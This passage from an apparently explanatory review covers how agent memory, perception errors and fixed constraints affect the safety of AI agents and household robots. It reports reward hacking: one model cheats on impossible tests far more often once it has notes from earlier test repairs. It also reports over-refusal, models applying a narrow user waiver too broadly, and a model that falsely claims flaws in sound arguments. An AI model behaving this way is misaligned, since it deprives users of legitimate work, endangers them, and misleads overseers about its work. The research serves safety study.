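Acting without checking counted as unsafe. These are the rates for 100 such tasks from everyday life:

| Model | No memory | With its own note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The cause here differs from that in the household study because the user really had waived confirmation, but only for a trivial chore. Judges rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction behind them. An owner who says "stop asking me" while a robot wipes the table could run into the same problem when the robot later tidies away medicines.

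The small effect on Fable 5 is encouraging, but greater capability doesn't protect against every version of the problem. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, then gave them tests that no correct program could pass. With notes from the repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only four percentage points. Fable 5's rate again barely changed.

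Notes that looked narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones. This weakens one of the main arguments for explicit rules, which is that people can read them. An inspector who finds nothing alarming in a robot's memory still has to test how the robot acts on it.

Tests of how accumulated experience changes an agent's caution need a comparison without memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an email agent working through a mailbox from the energy company Enron, dating from the period before it collapsed. Violations accumulated over time even for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore gave agents the same requests at different stages of memory growth and counted only violations that did not occur without memory. These increased as harmless material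 accumulated in memory. A robot manufacturer could do the same by repeating a fixed set of hazardous tasks after each month of learning, with the memory switched on and off.

### Storing refusals

A deployed robot will also receive some dangerous requests, so its memory may include refusals. The Harbin researchers simulated this by adding experience from 50 hazardous tasks to the agent's memory and leaving those tasks out of the later tests. In one version, the agent stored only refusals of these tasks. In another it stored only successful executions, and in a third it stored a mixture.

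Storing past executions made agents more dangerous. Storing refusals kept the rate of hazardous actions lowest but also lowered success on harmless tasks, and storing a mix of both gave results in between. The household results for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B follow this pattern, but the appendix shows them only as curves and does not give the size of either effect. The researchers interpret the lost success as over-refusal, which is plausible, but it could also include tasks that the agents attempted and failed.

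Liang and colleagues found a similar overreaction in feedback on written work. After users complained that lenient feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 wrote itself notes about being rigorous. It then claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Simple warnings about memory help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents on misleading memories, also finds that fixed instructions in the prompt are not enough.

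### Memory built for safety

In other experiments, memory made agents safer. After practice, NEXUS refused more dangerous tasks and fewer harmless ones, and the filter with a memory of incidents performed better than its static rules. These results are compatible with the household study because the agents learned from different things. Half of NEXUS's practice tasks were unsafe, and a separate check for danger ran before each action. The Harbin agents practised only on harmless tasks and learned from whether they had completed them.

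NEXUS may also have avoided over-refusal because its rules are formulas. Its formula about liquids and laptops blocks only plans that break it. When a past refusal is included in a prompt instead, the language model determines how broadly it applies, so a refusal to pour coffee on a laptop may make the model more likely to refuse other tasks involving cups.

SafeAgentBench mostly tests whether an agent goes along with a hazardous instruction, so the safe response is usually to refuse. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* deals with hazards that arise during harmless tasks, where the agent should remove the danger and finish the job. In that setting, a lesson about how to proceed can also be a safety lesson, such as turning off the burner before putting down the towel. Execution bias is therefore less of an obstacle, provided that the definition of success includes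 dealing with the hazard.

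## How perception errors damage learned rules

A robot that has learned to turn off the burner before putting down a towel still has to tell from camera images whether the burner is on, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A wrong reading can do damage when the robot is learning a rule, when it is judging whether an action did harm, or when it should be applying the rule.

| Error | In the kitchen | Consequence |
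|---|---|---|
| Misread scene during learning | A cold burner looks lit, and the towel is fine | The robot drops a requirement it needs |
| Misjudged outcome | The towel smoulders out of view | The robot records a dangerous placement as harmless |
| Misread scene during use | A lit burner looks cold | The rule is correct but does not stop the robot |

A fixed rule, such as a manufacturer's rule against cloth near flames, fails whenever the robot does not see the flame, but the error does not change the rule. A robot that learns its rules, however, can build a perception error into a rule and keep acting on it even when its later readings are correct.

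### One bad reading

The cautious algorithm drops a requirement once an action has gone well without it. Suppose the robot puts towels beside a cold burner, but its vision software misreads the burner as lit. No harm results, so the algorithm drops the requirement that the burner be off. From then on, the robot may put towels beside a burner that it correctly sees is lit.

Suppose the software makes this mistake in 1% of harmless placements, independently each time. The probability that the requirement is still in the rule after n placements is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 placements and 5% after 300, so the rule gets worse with more experience. If the towel's safety depends on five such requirements, each with the same error rate, the chance that all five remain after 100 placements is below 1%.

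Waiting for a fixed number of contrary readings before changing a rule only delays the problem. If the algorithm drops "burner off" after five false readings, it has an 18% chance of doing so within 300 placements and a 97% chance within 1,000.

A better test compares the number of contrary readings with the number expected from sensor errors alone. In 300 placements, the robot should expect about three false readings of a lit burner. If it drops the requirement that the burner be off only when more than 5% of harmless placements contradict it, the chance of a mistaken deletion after 300 placements is less than one in a million. The drawback is that the robot will refuse some safe placements. For example, if it works in the dark less than one time in 20, it would never learn that the light is unnecessary.

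These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a red kettle reflected in the steel hob looks like a flame every morning, the false readings accumulate just as correct ones would if the burner were lit. Taking ten pictures instead of one doesn't help, because the reflection is in all of them.

If a robot's camera never detects a pale gas flame, the log will record the burner as off even when a towel catches fire. An algorithm that compares accidents with successes must then attribute the fire to something else, such as the towel's colour. The learned rules may still require the burner to be off, but the robot will treat that requirement as met while the burner is lit.

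When a reading contradicts a rule, some newer methods lower the confidence assigned to the rule instead of discarding it. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes one such method, OHCAM, which keeps a probability for each of several candidate rules. OHCAM completed substantially more tasks than earlier methods in six standard planning problems, and the researchers also tried it on two tasks with a real robot arm. Its rules describe the effects of actions but not whether those effects are harmful.

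Rules about harm are harder to protect in this way. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar update for a simulated robot that learns a site's unstated requirements from yes-or-no feedback. After each verdict, the system multiplies each candidate rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it did not, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

In the kitchen example, the system might start with two equally likely rules, "towels only beside a cold burner" and "towels anywhere". If it misreads a cold burner as lit and places a towel there without harm, the cautious rule's probability falls from 50% to 5%. Later placements beside a cold burner don't help it recover, because both rules predict that they will go well. The system also moves every rule's weight slightly back towards its starting value before each job, but at the researchers' setting,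 100 uneventful placements would bring the cautious rule back to only about 13%, and another misreading would be expected by then. A towel scorching beside a visibly lit burner would restore the rule at once, but that is the kind of accident the rule is meant to prevent.

### Misjudged outcomes

If the robot uses its own camera to decide which actions were harmless, it will count an action as harmless even if that action makes a towel start to smoulder after the robot has turned away.

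Suppose a lit burner scorches every towel placed beside it, and robots detect 90% of scorched towels. After ten such placements across a fleet, there is a 65% chance that at least one robot has recorded a scorched towel as harmless. One such recording is enough for the cautious algorithm to treat the placement as safe. Mistaking a harmless event for a harmful one does less damage. If steam from a kettle looks like smoke, the algorithm loses one usable recording, or a robot that writes prohibitions adds one it doesn't need.

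Whether a robot completes a movement is a poor guide to whether it caused harm. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether a movement worked and whether its result was acceptable, and the learner infers nothing about the hidden requirement from a failed movement. In one pilot, a simulated robot physically completed 108 of 120 jobs, but only 96 met both the hidden requirement and the original goal. A robot that learned from physical completion alone would have stored the other 12 as good examples. The simulator supplied the verdicts, which were always correct, so the pilot did not test how well a robot would judge its own work.

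*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can recognise a dangerous room. An agent explores a simulated home for up to 20 steps and reports the hazards it sees. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards in total. The fire hazards are flammable things near a heat source, much like the tea towel beside the hob. The table shows the share of hazards that each inspector found.

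| Inspector | All hazards | Fire | Child safety | Falling objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (50 tasks) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 30% | 43% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 19% | 18% | 4% | 3% |

Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to filter the test scenes, so it had already confirmed every hazard when given ten clear views and told what to look for. It still missed most of them when it had to find them unaided. This was partly because of where it looked, as 58% of its actions were turns on the spot. A robot checking its own towel already has the location, so it may do better than these figures suggest if it goes back to check.

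Training also helps. A small open model found 2% of the fire hazards at first and 51% after training on inspections of other simulated homes. But a robot using the trained model to label its own experience could still record about half of the fire hazards it encounters as ordinary rooms.

### Misreadings during use

Even a perfect rule works only if the robot recognises the situation it covers. Suppose a set of rules covers 94% of the hazards in a home and the robot detects 90% of hazards. If the two are independent, the rules stop:

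0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846, or about 85%

Detection failures and gaps in the rules may not be independent. A robot cannot learn from its own observations about something its camera never shows, so the hazards it fails to detect may be largely the ones for which it has no rule. If the two overlapped as much as possible, the rules would stop 90% of hazards. But almost any sensible set of rules covers pills and needles, which are small and easy to miss. If rules covered every undetected hazard, they would stop 84%.

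Whether perception errors are independent matters much more when a rule needs several readings. To apply the towel rule, the robot has to recognise the cloth, the hob and the flame. If it gets each right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time, and the share of hazards stopped falls from 85% to 69%. If the same bad light causes all three errors, the share stays near 85%. Independent errors do less harm when the robot takes a second look, which then raises detection from 90% to 99%. A second look adds nothing if the camera cannot see the flame at all.

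The same sums apply to fixed constraints, which depend on the same detector.

Measured detection rates are often well below 90% when timing counts. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (separate from the similarly named inspection test), Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous at home, some from a simulator and others from a video generator. Each model watched two-second clips and had to answer "Safe" or give the time the danger began.

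People marked the moment the robot first moved towards danger and the moment harm became hard to avoid. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the first moment and at least 200 milliseconds before the second.

| System | Alarm at any time | Too early | Timely | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
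| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| HD-Guard | 87% | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |

("Missed" seems to include alarms after the accident, which would explain why it and "alarm at any time" add up to more than 100%.)

If every early or timely alarm stopped the robot, Claude Opus 4.1 would prevent 82% of these accidents and GPT-5.1 would prevent 52%. But most of those stops would come before the robot had done anything dangerous. Because every video contains a hazard, the test cannot measure how often the models would interrupt harmless work.

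The boundary between early and timely is also imprecise, because two people marking the same video differed by about a second on average on when the danger began. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A robot may detect a danger before it causes harm and still stop too late. Pu and colleagues built HD-Guard, which combines a fast model that monitors continuously with a slower one that examines doubtful scenes. In one video, a robot watering a plant spilled water onto a radio. The fast model raised the alarm at 2.33 seconds, before the water landed at 2.60, but because of delays elsewhere in the system, the robot didn't stop until 3.89.

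### What camera errors cost a learner

Some of the best results for learned rules come from setups that avoid the problem of perception. NEXUS received object states from the simulator, and NeSyC and RPMS learned many of their rules in ALFWorld, which describes its rooms in text. These results show how well an agent can learn from correct facts.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse a learner performs when it has to get its facts from a camera. They simulated 150 tabletop sites, each with an unstated requirement, such as which object the robot should move. After four training jobs, the robot did 36 scored jobs. It got 1 point for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for holding off.

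The vision software was good by most standards. It was about 97% accurate at detecting whether an object was present and 99% accurate at identifying colour, although colour accuracy was only 70% for objects whose usual colours the researchers had swapped. Its median position error was about 4 cm.

On new scenes, a learner that combined explicit rules with a simple statistical model scored 0.551 points per job with facts from the camera and 0.682 with true facts from the simulator. Over 36 jobs, the difference adds up to 4.7 points, equivalent to acting correctly on about five jobs instead of holding off, or getting two or three right instead of wrong. A robot that knew the requirement from the start scored 0.861, so perception errors account for about 40% of the learner's shortfall. Much of the rest comes from receiving feedback only on its own choices and from gaps in the kinds of rule it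 could consider.

The researchers tried three ways to close the gap without replacing the underlying vision model:

| Fix | Change in points per job |
|---|---|
| Using the vision software's own uncertainty | +0.011 |
| Locating objects with depth data | −0.002 |
| Adding a separate object detector | +0.002 |

Even the best of these three recovered less than a tenth of the loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improving the vision model may be more useful, which makes sense if the information is already missing when the rule learner receives its facts. They ran these trials on sites they had already used in development and report no error margins, so all three effects could be zero.

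The experiment cannot show whether the damage arose during learning or during use, because the comparison switched to true facts in both stages. It also provides little evidence about danger, since moving the wrong object always carries the same one-point penalty. Zhang and colleagues make no safety claim, and they excluded their one study of unequal harms as invalid.

### Acting on an uncertain reading

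If the vision software gives a 30% chance that the burner is lit, a yes-or-no rule has to round this to "off" and ignore the danger. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probability and feed it into the safety rule. Their shield then adjusts how likely the agent is to choose each action:

new probability = old probability × chance that this action is safe / average chance of safety

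The average weights each action by the probability that the agent would choose it without the shield. Suppose the robot would put the towel beside the hob 80% of the time and on a distant table 20% of the time. If a lit burner scorches a towel 90% of the time, the hob is safe with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the table is safe with probability 1. The average is 0.784, so the shield lowers the probability of choosing the hob from 80% to about 74%.

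This is better than ignoring the danger, but the robot would still usually accept a 27% chance of scorching the towel. Yang and colleagues also penalise unsafe choices during training, which should gradually make the agent less likely to choose the hob. A household would also want a hard limit, such as forbidding any placement with less than a 99.9% chance of being safe.

In three simple games, agents whose sensors were noisy but more than 99% accurate committed 24.5% fewer violations with this method than with a yes-or-no shield. With perfect sensors, the reduction was 25.7%, so most of the benefit probably came from how the agents learned rather than from better handling of noise. The method also treats sensor readings as independent unless a rule links them, and it takes the safety rules as given, so it cannot restore a condition, such as "burner off", that a rule has lost.

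Another approach is to have the vision software return every state that it cannot rule out. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allow an action only if it is safe in all of those states. If the software returns "on or off" for the burner, the robot has to put the towel elsewhere. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes each set of states large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method needs labelled images that resemble the ones the robot will see.

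The 95% is an average over all images. If the burner is lit in only 3% of them, software that always returned "off" would be right 97% of the time and meet the target, but it would miss every flame. The shield can also leave the agent with no permitted action, and a person then has to take over. Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system was less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than with one that assumed perfect vision.

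*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) deals with rare states by estimating error rates separately for each true state. It also allows for having few labelled images. If the software misreads none of the labelled images of lit burners, the same reasoning as the rule of three gives an upper bound on its miss rate of about 3% with 100 images, but 26% with ten.

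Suppose that the burner is lit 10% of the time, that the software never misreads a cold burner, and that it reports "off". If the software has made no mistakes on 100 images, the chance that the burner is really lit is at most 0.3%, but if it has made none on just ten images, the chance could be as high as 2.8%. A shield that requires 99% certainty would therefore allow the towel in the first case and block it in the second.

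This shield also carries its estimate forward over time. If the robot detected a lit burner a minute ago and a saucepan now hides the flame, the estimate doesn't change to "off" just because the flame is out of sight. HD-Guard had no such memory. In one video, its slower model missed ice falling from frozen nuggets because it received only the most recent frames, and the system did not stop the robot until the hot oil was already splashing.

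To track things it can't see, the robot needs to know how likely they are to change while out of view. Scarbro and Mangal assume these probabilities are known exactly, but few families would know how often somebody lights a burner while the robot is in another room. The guarantee also no longer holds if the error rates in a new home fall outside the estimated range. Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four problems, including taxiing aircraft and balancing a pole, and it was generally safer than existing shields. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest problems.

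Tracking can also help during learning. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a learner that works from images in which some facts are hidden. It narrows down what those facts could have been using other images, the robot's actions and a complete description of the final state. In a home, somebody would have to supply that description, and a family member might change the burner between two images.

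### A second sensor or a person

A heat sensor could detect a pale flame that the camera misses. If the two sensors each miss 10% of lit burners independently, the robot misses only 1%. But a large pan on the burner might hide both the flame and the heat, in which case the heat sensor adds little.

A second vision-language model given the same images is likely to add less. Each of the eight untrained models in Yao and colleagues' test found fewer than 15% of falling-object hazards and fewer than 18% of child-safety hazards. Even if the two best models missed falling-object hazards independently, together they would find only about a quarter of them.

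A person is a much better inspector, but the robot has to decide when to ask for help. Zhang and colleagues let their robot ask up to three questions in 36 jobs, whenever its confidence in its preferred action was between 25% and 75%. On new scenes, it asked fewer than two questions on average, and its wrong actions fell from 12.4 to 11.1 per 100 jobs.

Overconfidence limits the benefit. In an earlier demonstration, the researchers changed the requirement from a white plate to a blue one without telling the robot. It put the bowl on the white plate three more times and never asked, because its confidence had fallen only to about 84%. A robot that always mistakes a reflection for a flame would be just as confident.

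It may therefore be better for the robot to ask questions only when an error could have serious consequences. For example, it could show its owner the image before dropping a requirement that protects against fire. If it misread one placement in 100, it would ask roughly three needless questions in 300 placements, which most owners would probably tolerate. Asking about every fact in the scene graph would be far more annoying, so somebody would have to decide in advance which requirements matter enough to ask about.

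### Withdrawing a bad rule

Sometimes a misreading has already changed a rule by the time the robot or its manufacturer discovers it. If the robot has kept only the finished list of requirements, it cannot tell which deletions were mistakes. A robot that uses the cautious algorithm and has kept its recordings can simply remove the bad one and work out the list again from the rest. "Burner off" then returns to the list unless another recording also contradicts it.

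The robot has to keep the original images, because a scene graph made from a misread image contains only the error. With the images, a manufacturer that improves its vision software could run it on years of old recordings and correct every record in which the kettle's reflection was mistaken for a flame. Any other robot that received the faulty rule would need the correction too. The drawback is privacy, since somebody would be storing pictures of the inside of people's homes for years.

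Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of withdrawal in a version of their system. When an action turns out to be unacceptable, the robot deletes its earlier records of that action being acceptable in what looked like the same situation. After unannounced changes to the requirement, this raised the score from 0.351 to 0.378 points per job, compared with 0.883 for a robot that always knew the current requirement. The deletion applies only to remembered cases, and the researchers say that how to make the rules themselves recover is still unsolved.

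In the kitchen, this method would not act until a towel had burned. If the robot had seen the burner's flame, it would then delete the false record of a harmless placement beside a lit burner. If it had missed the flame, it would record the fire as having happened with the burner off, delete its correct records of towels beside cold burners, and keep the false one.

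## Constraints fixed before deployment

A robot can't alter a rule that its manufacturer has locked, even if it fails to detect a flame and learns the wrong lesson about towels. Fixed constraints also apply before the robot has experienced a fire, and people can read and test them before it goes on sale. Software outside the planner can enforce them even when the planner proposes an unsafe action.

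How well a fixed constraint works depends partly on what it controls. It can block a step in a plan, limit the movement of an arm or trigger a check in the robot's software. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, that filtering the wording of requests is not enough, because a harmless-sounding request such as "put the towel on the worktop" can lead to a dangerous action.

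### Blocking steps in a plan

The system in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, published in 2023, translates English constraints into temporal logic and combines them into one formula. It then converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states that tracks the robot's progress on each constraint. If the language model proposes an action that would break a constraint, the system removes the action, explains the problem in the prompt and asks for another. The agent also cannot declare a task finished while it still has to do something to satisfy a constraint. For example, if it has lit a burner that must eventually be off, it has to turn the burner off first.

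The researchers tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five constraints per task. GPT-4 controlled the agents. One set of tests constrained only the order in which the agents visited rooms, and the other also constrained their handling of objects.

| Agent | Rooms: constraints obeyed | Rooms: tasks completed | Objects: constraints obeyed | Objects: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
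| No constraints given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% scores are unsurprising because the simulator supplied the true state of the home, so with correct formulas the software should let no violation through. The agent still completed 98% of its tasks, which is more informative. Experts have to read the translations because mistakes in the unchecked formulas led to violations and made the agent fail at tasks it could have done.

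The chip again scored 100% on a real Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten constraints. An agent with the constraints in its prompt obeyed them all in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five constraints. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. The experiment measured obedience rather than protection from harm, because many of the constraints were arbitrary, such as not going to the bedside table before the bookshelf.

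VIRF, the system in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checks plans against rules about real household dangers. It simulates a plan one step at a time and uses a logical reasoner to check whether each resulting state is unsafe. One published rule defines a lit burner with bread on it as unsafe. If an engineer replaced "bread on it" with "a flammable object near it", the rule would cover the tea towel. VIRF would then reject a plan to put the towel beside a cold burner and light the burner four steps later, because the last step would create an unsafe state.

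VIRF also gives the planner the reasons a plan is unsafe. In one example, a robot plans to heat soup by putting a metal pot in a microwave. The reasoner finds no problem until the last step, when the microwave is turned on. The planner then receives a report that lists the pot, its material and the state of the microwave, and it revises the plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl.

The main test had 210 kitchen tasks adapted from SafeAgentBench, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

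| Agent | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals achieved | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Checker that only rejects | 0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| Checker that gives reasons (VIRF) | 0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Giving the planner the rules accounted for most of the reduction in hazardous plans. The checker then eliminated the remaining hazardous plans, which were 0.9% of the total, or about two in 210. Enforcement therefore made much less difference here than in the safety chip's tests, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 follows written rules better than the 2023 version of GPT-4. But a safeguard has to work even when the planner ignores its instructions, and only the checker does this.

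Finding no hazardous plans in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, by the rule of three. With a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, 1.3% of VIRF's final plans contained a hazardous action, so some dangers evidently got past the rules. Wu and colleagues also relabelled some of the test tasks, for example classing whole potatoes in a microwave as unsafe because they can explode, so the test and the rules partly reflect the same people's idea of danger.

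The researchers also corrected the scene descriptions by hand, so the results measure reasoning without the perception errors a real robot would make. VIRF's own vision system scored 76.3% on a measure of object-labelling accuracy and took almost three minutes per scene.

### Generated rules that people approve in advance

Constraints fixed before deployment need not be written by hand. For VIRF, a language model drafted rules from about 40 safety documents, including advice from fire departments and food agencies, and had to cite the sentences behind each rule. Three experts reviewed the 124 drafts over two working days, accepting 63 unchanged, editing 29 and rejecting 32. Some drafts were too broad, such as a rule about all liquids that should have covered only flammable ones, and others described hazards that the source did not support.

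The robot has 92 approved rules, 13 that the researchers wrote themselves and 9 that describe how actions work, and it cannot change any of them. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) mention another project, ASIMOV, that explores how to generate and judge rules for robots.

Wu and colleagues tested the two main sources of rules separately. With only the rules from documents, 11.0% of plans contained a hazardous action, hardly better than the 11.9% with no rules. With only the handwritten common-sense rules, 1.0% did.

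The test favoured the handwritten rules, so this result may understate how useful the 92 generated rules are. About 45% of the test's hazardous situations came from simple actions such as throwing, breaking or dropping things, which safety leaflets for people rarely mention. Another 28% of the generated rules cover food safety and chemicals, which the simulator can barely represent. It has no raw meat to contaminate a chopping board and no children to keep away from a knife.

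This also limits the claim that people can test fixed constraints before sale. They can read a rule about children and knives and check that it does not contradict the others, but they cannot test whether it works in a simulator without children. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing VIRF on three computer-generated pictures of hazardous kitchens. In one test, the user asked the robot to pour water into a pan of hot oil. VIRF refused, while the planner without rules went ahead. Three deliberately clear pictures are weak evidence about real kitchens, but they show that the generated rules contain knowledge the planner failed to use.

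### Limiting a movement

VIRF's reasoner takes one or two seconds to check a step, which is too slow if a child runs in front of a moving arm. It also treats "put the towel on the worktop" as a single step, although the arm might swing the towel through a flame on the way. For these reasons, engineers also put constraints in the controller.

One way to do this is with a control barrier function. It gives each situation a number, h, which is zero or above when the situation is safe. Suppose a robot must keep a towel at least 0.3 m from a flame, and d is the current distance:

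h = d − 0.3

The controller limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α sets how cautious the robot is. With α(h) = 2h, for example, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to flame | h | Limit on the towel's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | Approach at no more than 1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 | Approach at no more than 0.2 m/s |
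| 0.3 m | 0 | No closer |
| 0.2 m | −0.1 | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |

If the planner's command would move the towel towards the flame at 0.5 m/s, the controller allows that speed when the towel is 0.8 m from the flame but reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.4 m. It does not restrict sideways movement, because that barely changes the distance.

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes E2-CARE, a system for robots that feed, wash and groom people or cook near them. Engineers define its hard constraints in advance, such as the robot's joint limits and a minimum distance from people. A language model writes soft constraints for each new action, such as not blocking the user's view of the television.

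The controller looks for the joint velocities u that are closest to the commanded ones, u_cmd, by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + s₁² + s₂² + …

For a hard constraint, h has to satisfy the condition above. For soft constraint number i, the condition is looser:

rate of change of hᵢ ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) − sᵢ

The slack sᵢ lets the robot break a soft constraint, with a penalty for doing so. For example, the robot will block the television if that is the only way to avoid hitting someone. Solving the problem takes about 0.15 milliseconds, and less than 0.3 milliseconds even with 1,000 constraints.

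The guarantee does not account for other people's movement, because the published equations include only the robot's. Someone who walks quickly towards the robot can therefore break the minimum distance even when the controller works correctly. The controller would then make the robot retreat if it can, as in the last row of the table. E2-CARE also limits how far the controller may change a command. If avoiding someone needs a bigger change, no solution satisfies every condition, and the robot needs another way to stop.

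The Cornell University team tested E2-CARE in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with assistive equipment such as hospital beds. Three annotators listed the constraints for each scenario. The robot met all of them in 96.1% of time steps when it fed someone watching television, but in only 65.9% when it washed someone in bed. Even with perfect perception, the figure for washing was only 73.5%. These scores combine hard and soft constraints, so they don't measure how often the robot did anything dangerous.

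A controller with only a fixed set of constraints scored between 42% and 69%. This is evidence against relying on fixed constraints alone, although some of the shortfall probably concerned comfort rather than danger. E2-CARE's language model also missed between 5% and 11% of the annotators' constraints, depending on the type of task, even with a correct description of the scene.

Some of the constraints that the language model has to supply concern safety rather than comfort. The printed example of hard constraints for cutting with a knife covers joint limits, collisions and distance from people, but not the direction of the blade. The language model therefore appears to write the rule against pointing a knife at someone during the task, as a constraint that the controller may relax. A manufacturer could make this rule a hard constraint before deployment, because its importance doesn't depend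 on the particular kitchen.

The researchers also tried the system on two real robot arms, with five participants per scenario. Participants rated it safer and more appropriate than a version without constraints, which the researchers did not use near people when knives were involved. The ratings measure how safe the participants felt, and all the participants were aged 20 to 26. The intended users are older people with limited mobility, who may find it harder to move out of the way.

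### Checks that the model cannot skip

Designers also have to ensure that the checks run, because a language model that can choose when to check its work may skip the check when it is confident, even if it is wrong. Thea, described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), removes this choice for one kind of check. The model picks one action at a time, and the surrounding software carries it out. After every action that handles an object, the software runs an evaluator that judges whether the action worked. The model never sees the condition that the evaluator uses, so it has less opportunity to aim to pass the test instead of completing the task.

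Wang and colleagues calculate how much such checks can help. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds on one attempt, a the accuracy of the evaluator and k the number of attempts allowed. The robot repeats a step whenever the evaluator reports a failure, which happens with probability:

r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a

The chance that the step really succeeds and the evaluator accepts it within k attempts is:

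p × a × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

If each step succeeds 85% of the time, a robot without checks finishes a ten-step chore 20% of the time. Allowing five attempts per step, with an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, raises this to 82%. If the evaluator is right only half the time, the robot finishes the chore 14% of the time, less often than with no checks.

The formula assumes that the robot can try again, which is true if it drops a towel but not if it burns one. Checking after an action therefore helps the robot finish chores, but a check meant to prevent harm usually has to run before the action. The evaluator would also count a towel left beside a lit burner as a success unless somebody had included the burner in its definition of success. Wang and colleagues ran Thea on three kinds of robot, which shows that the design is practical, but the calculation covers completed chores, not accidents.

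The three kinds of constraint apply to the tea towel at different times. VIRF could reject a plan that would leave the towel beside a lit burner, a barrier function could keep the towel away from the flame while the arm carries it, and a check like Thea's could inspect the worktop afterwards. None of them helps if a family member lights the burner after that inspection. An automatic cut-off on the hob would still help, and it doesn't need to recognise a towel.

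### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to fixed constraints is that nobody can list every danger in a home. In their position paper, Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot obeys a rule to keep its arm away from the pitcher, but as it lifts the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor.

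Better enforcement would not have protected the pitcher, because the rule doesn't cover the cord. Tsai and colleagues found some support for this in 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety boundaries for a four-legged robot from camera images. The remaining failures occurred because CORE misunderstood the scene or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because the robot crossed a correct boundary.

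Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in VIRF. A checker's proof that a plan follows the rules doesn't show that the rules are complete, and they warn that an error or omission in VIRF's knowledge base "could still lead to catastrophic failure". They also warn that the word "verifiable" may give people a false sense of security.

General rules reduce the problem. VIRF's rules refer to materials and properties where possible, so a rule about conductive objects near live appliances covers a screwdriver as well as a fork. VIRF also doesn't treat missing information as false, so if the material of a container in a running microwave is unknown, it can ask the user instead of assuming that the container is safe. This works because somebody has already listed material as relevant to safety, but a robot with no concept of a snagged cord would have no reason to ask about one.

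Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should keep people safe in situations its designers didn't foresee, even if it can't finish the task. If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, they want it to look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp. This is sensible, but the robot would first have to suspect that the cord might pass through the handle. They do not claim that any set of measures would make a robot safe in every home.

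Still, incompleteness is a poor reason to replace fixed constraints with learned ones, because a robot that learns only from accidents also wouldn't have a rule about cords until something broke. But because fixed rules are incomplete, a household shouldn't treat a long list of them as proof that its robot is safe.

### When a rule blocks too much

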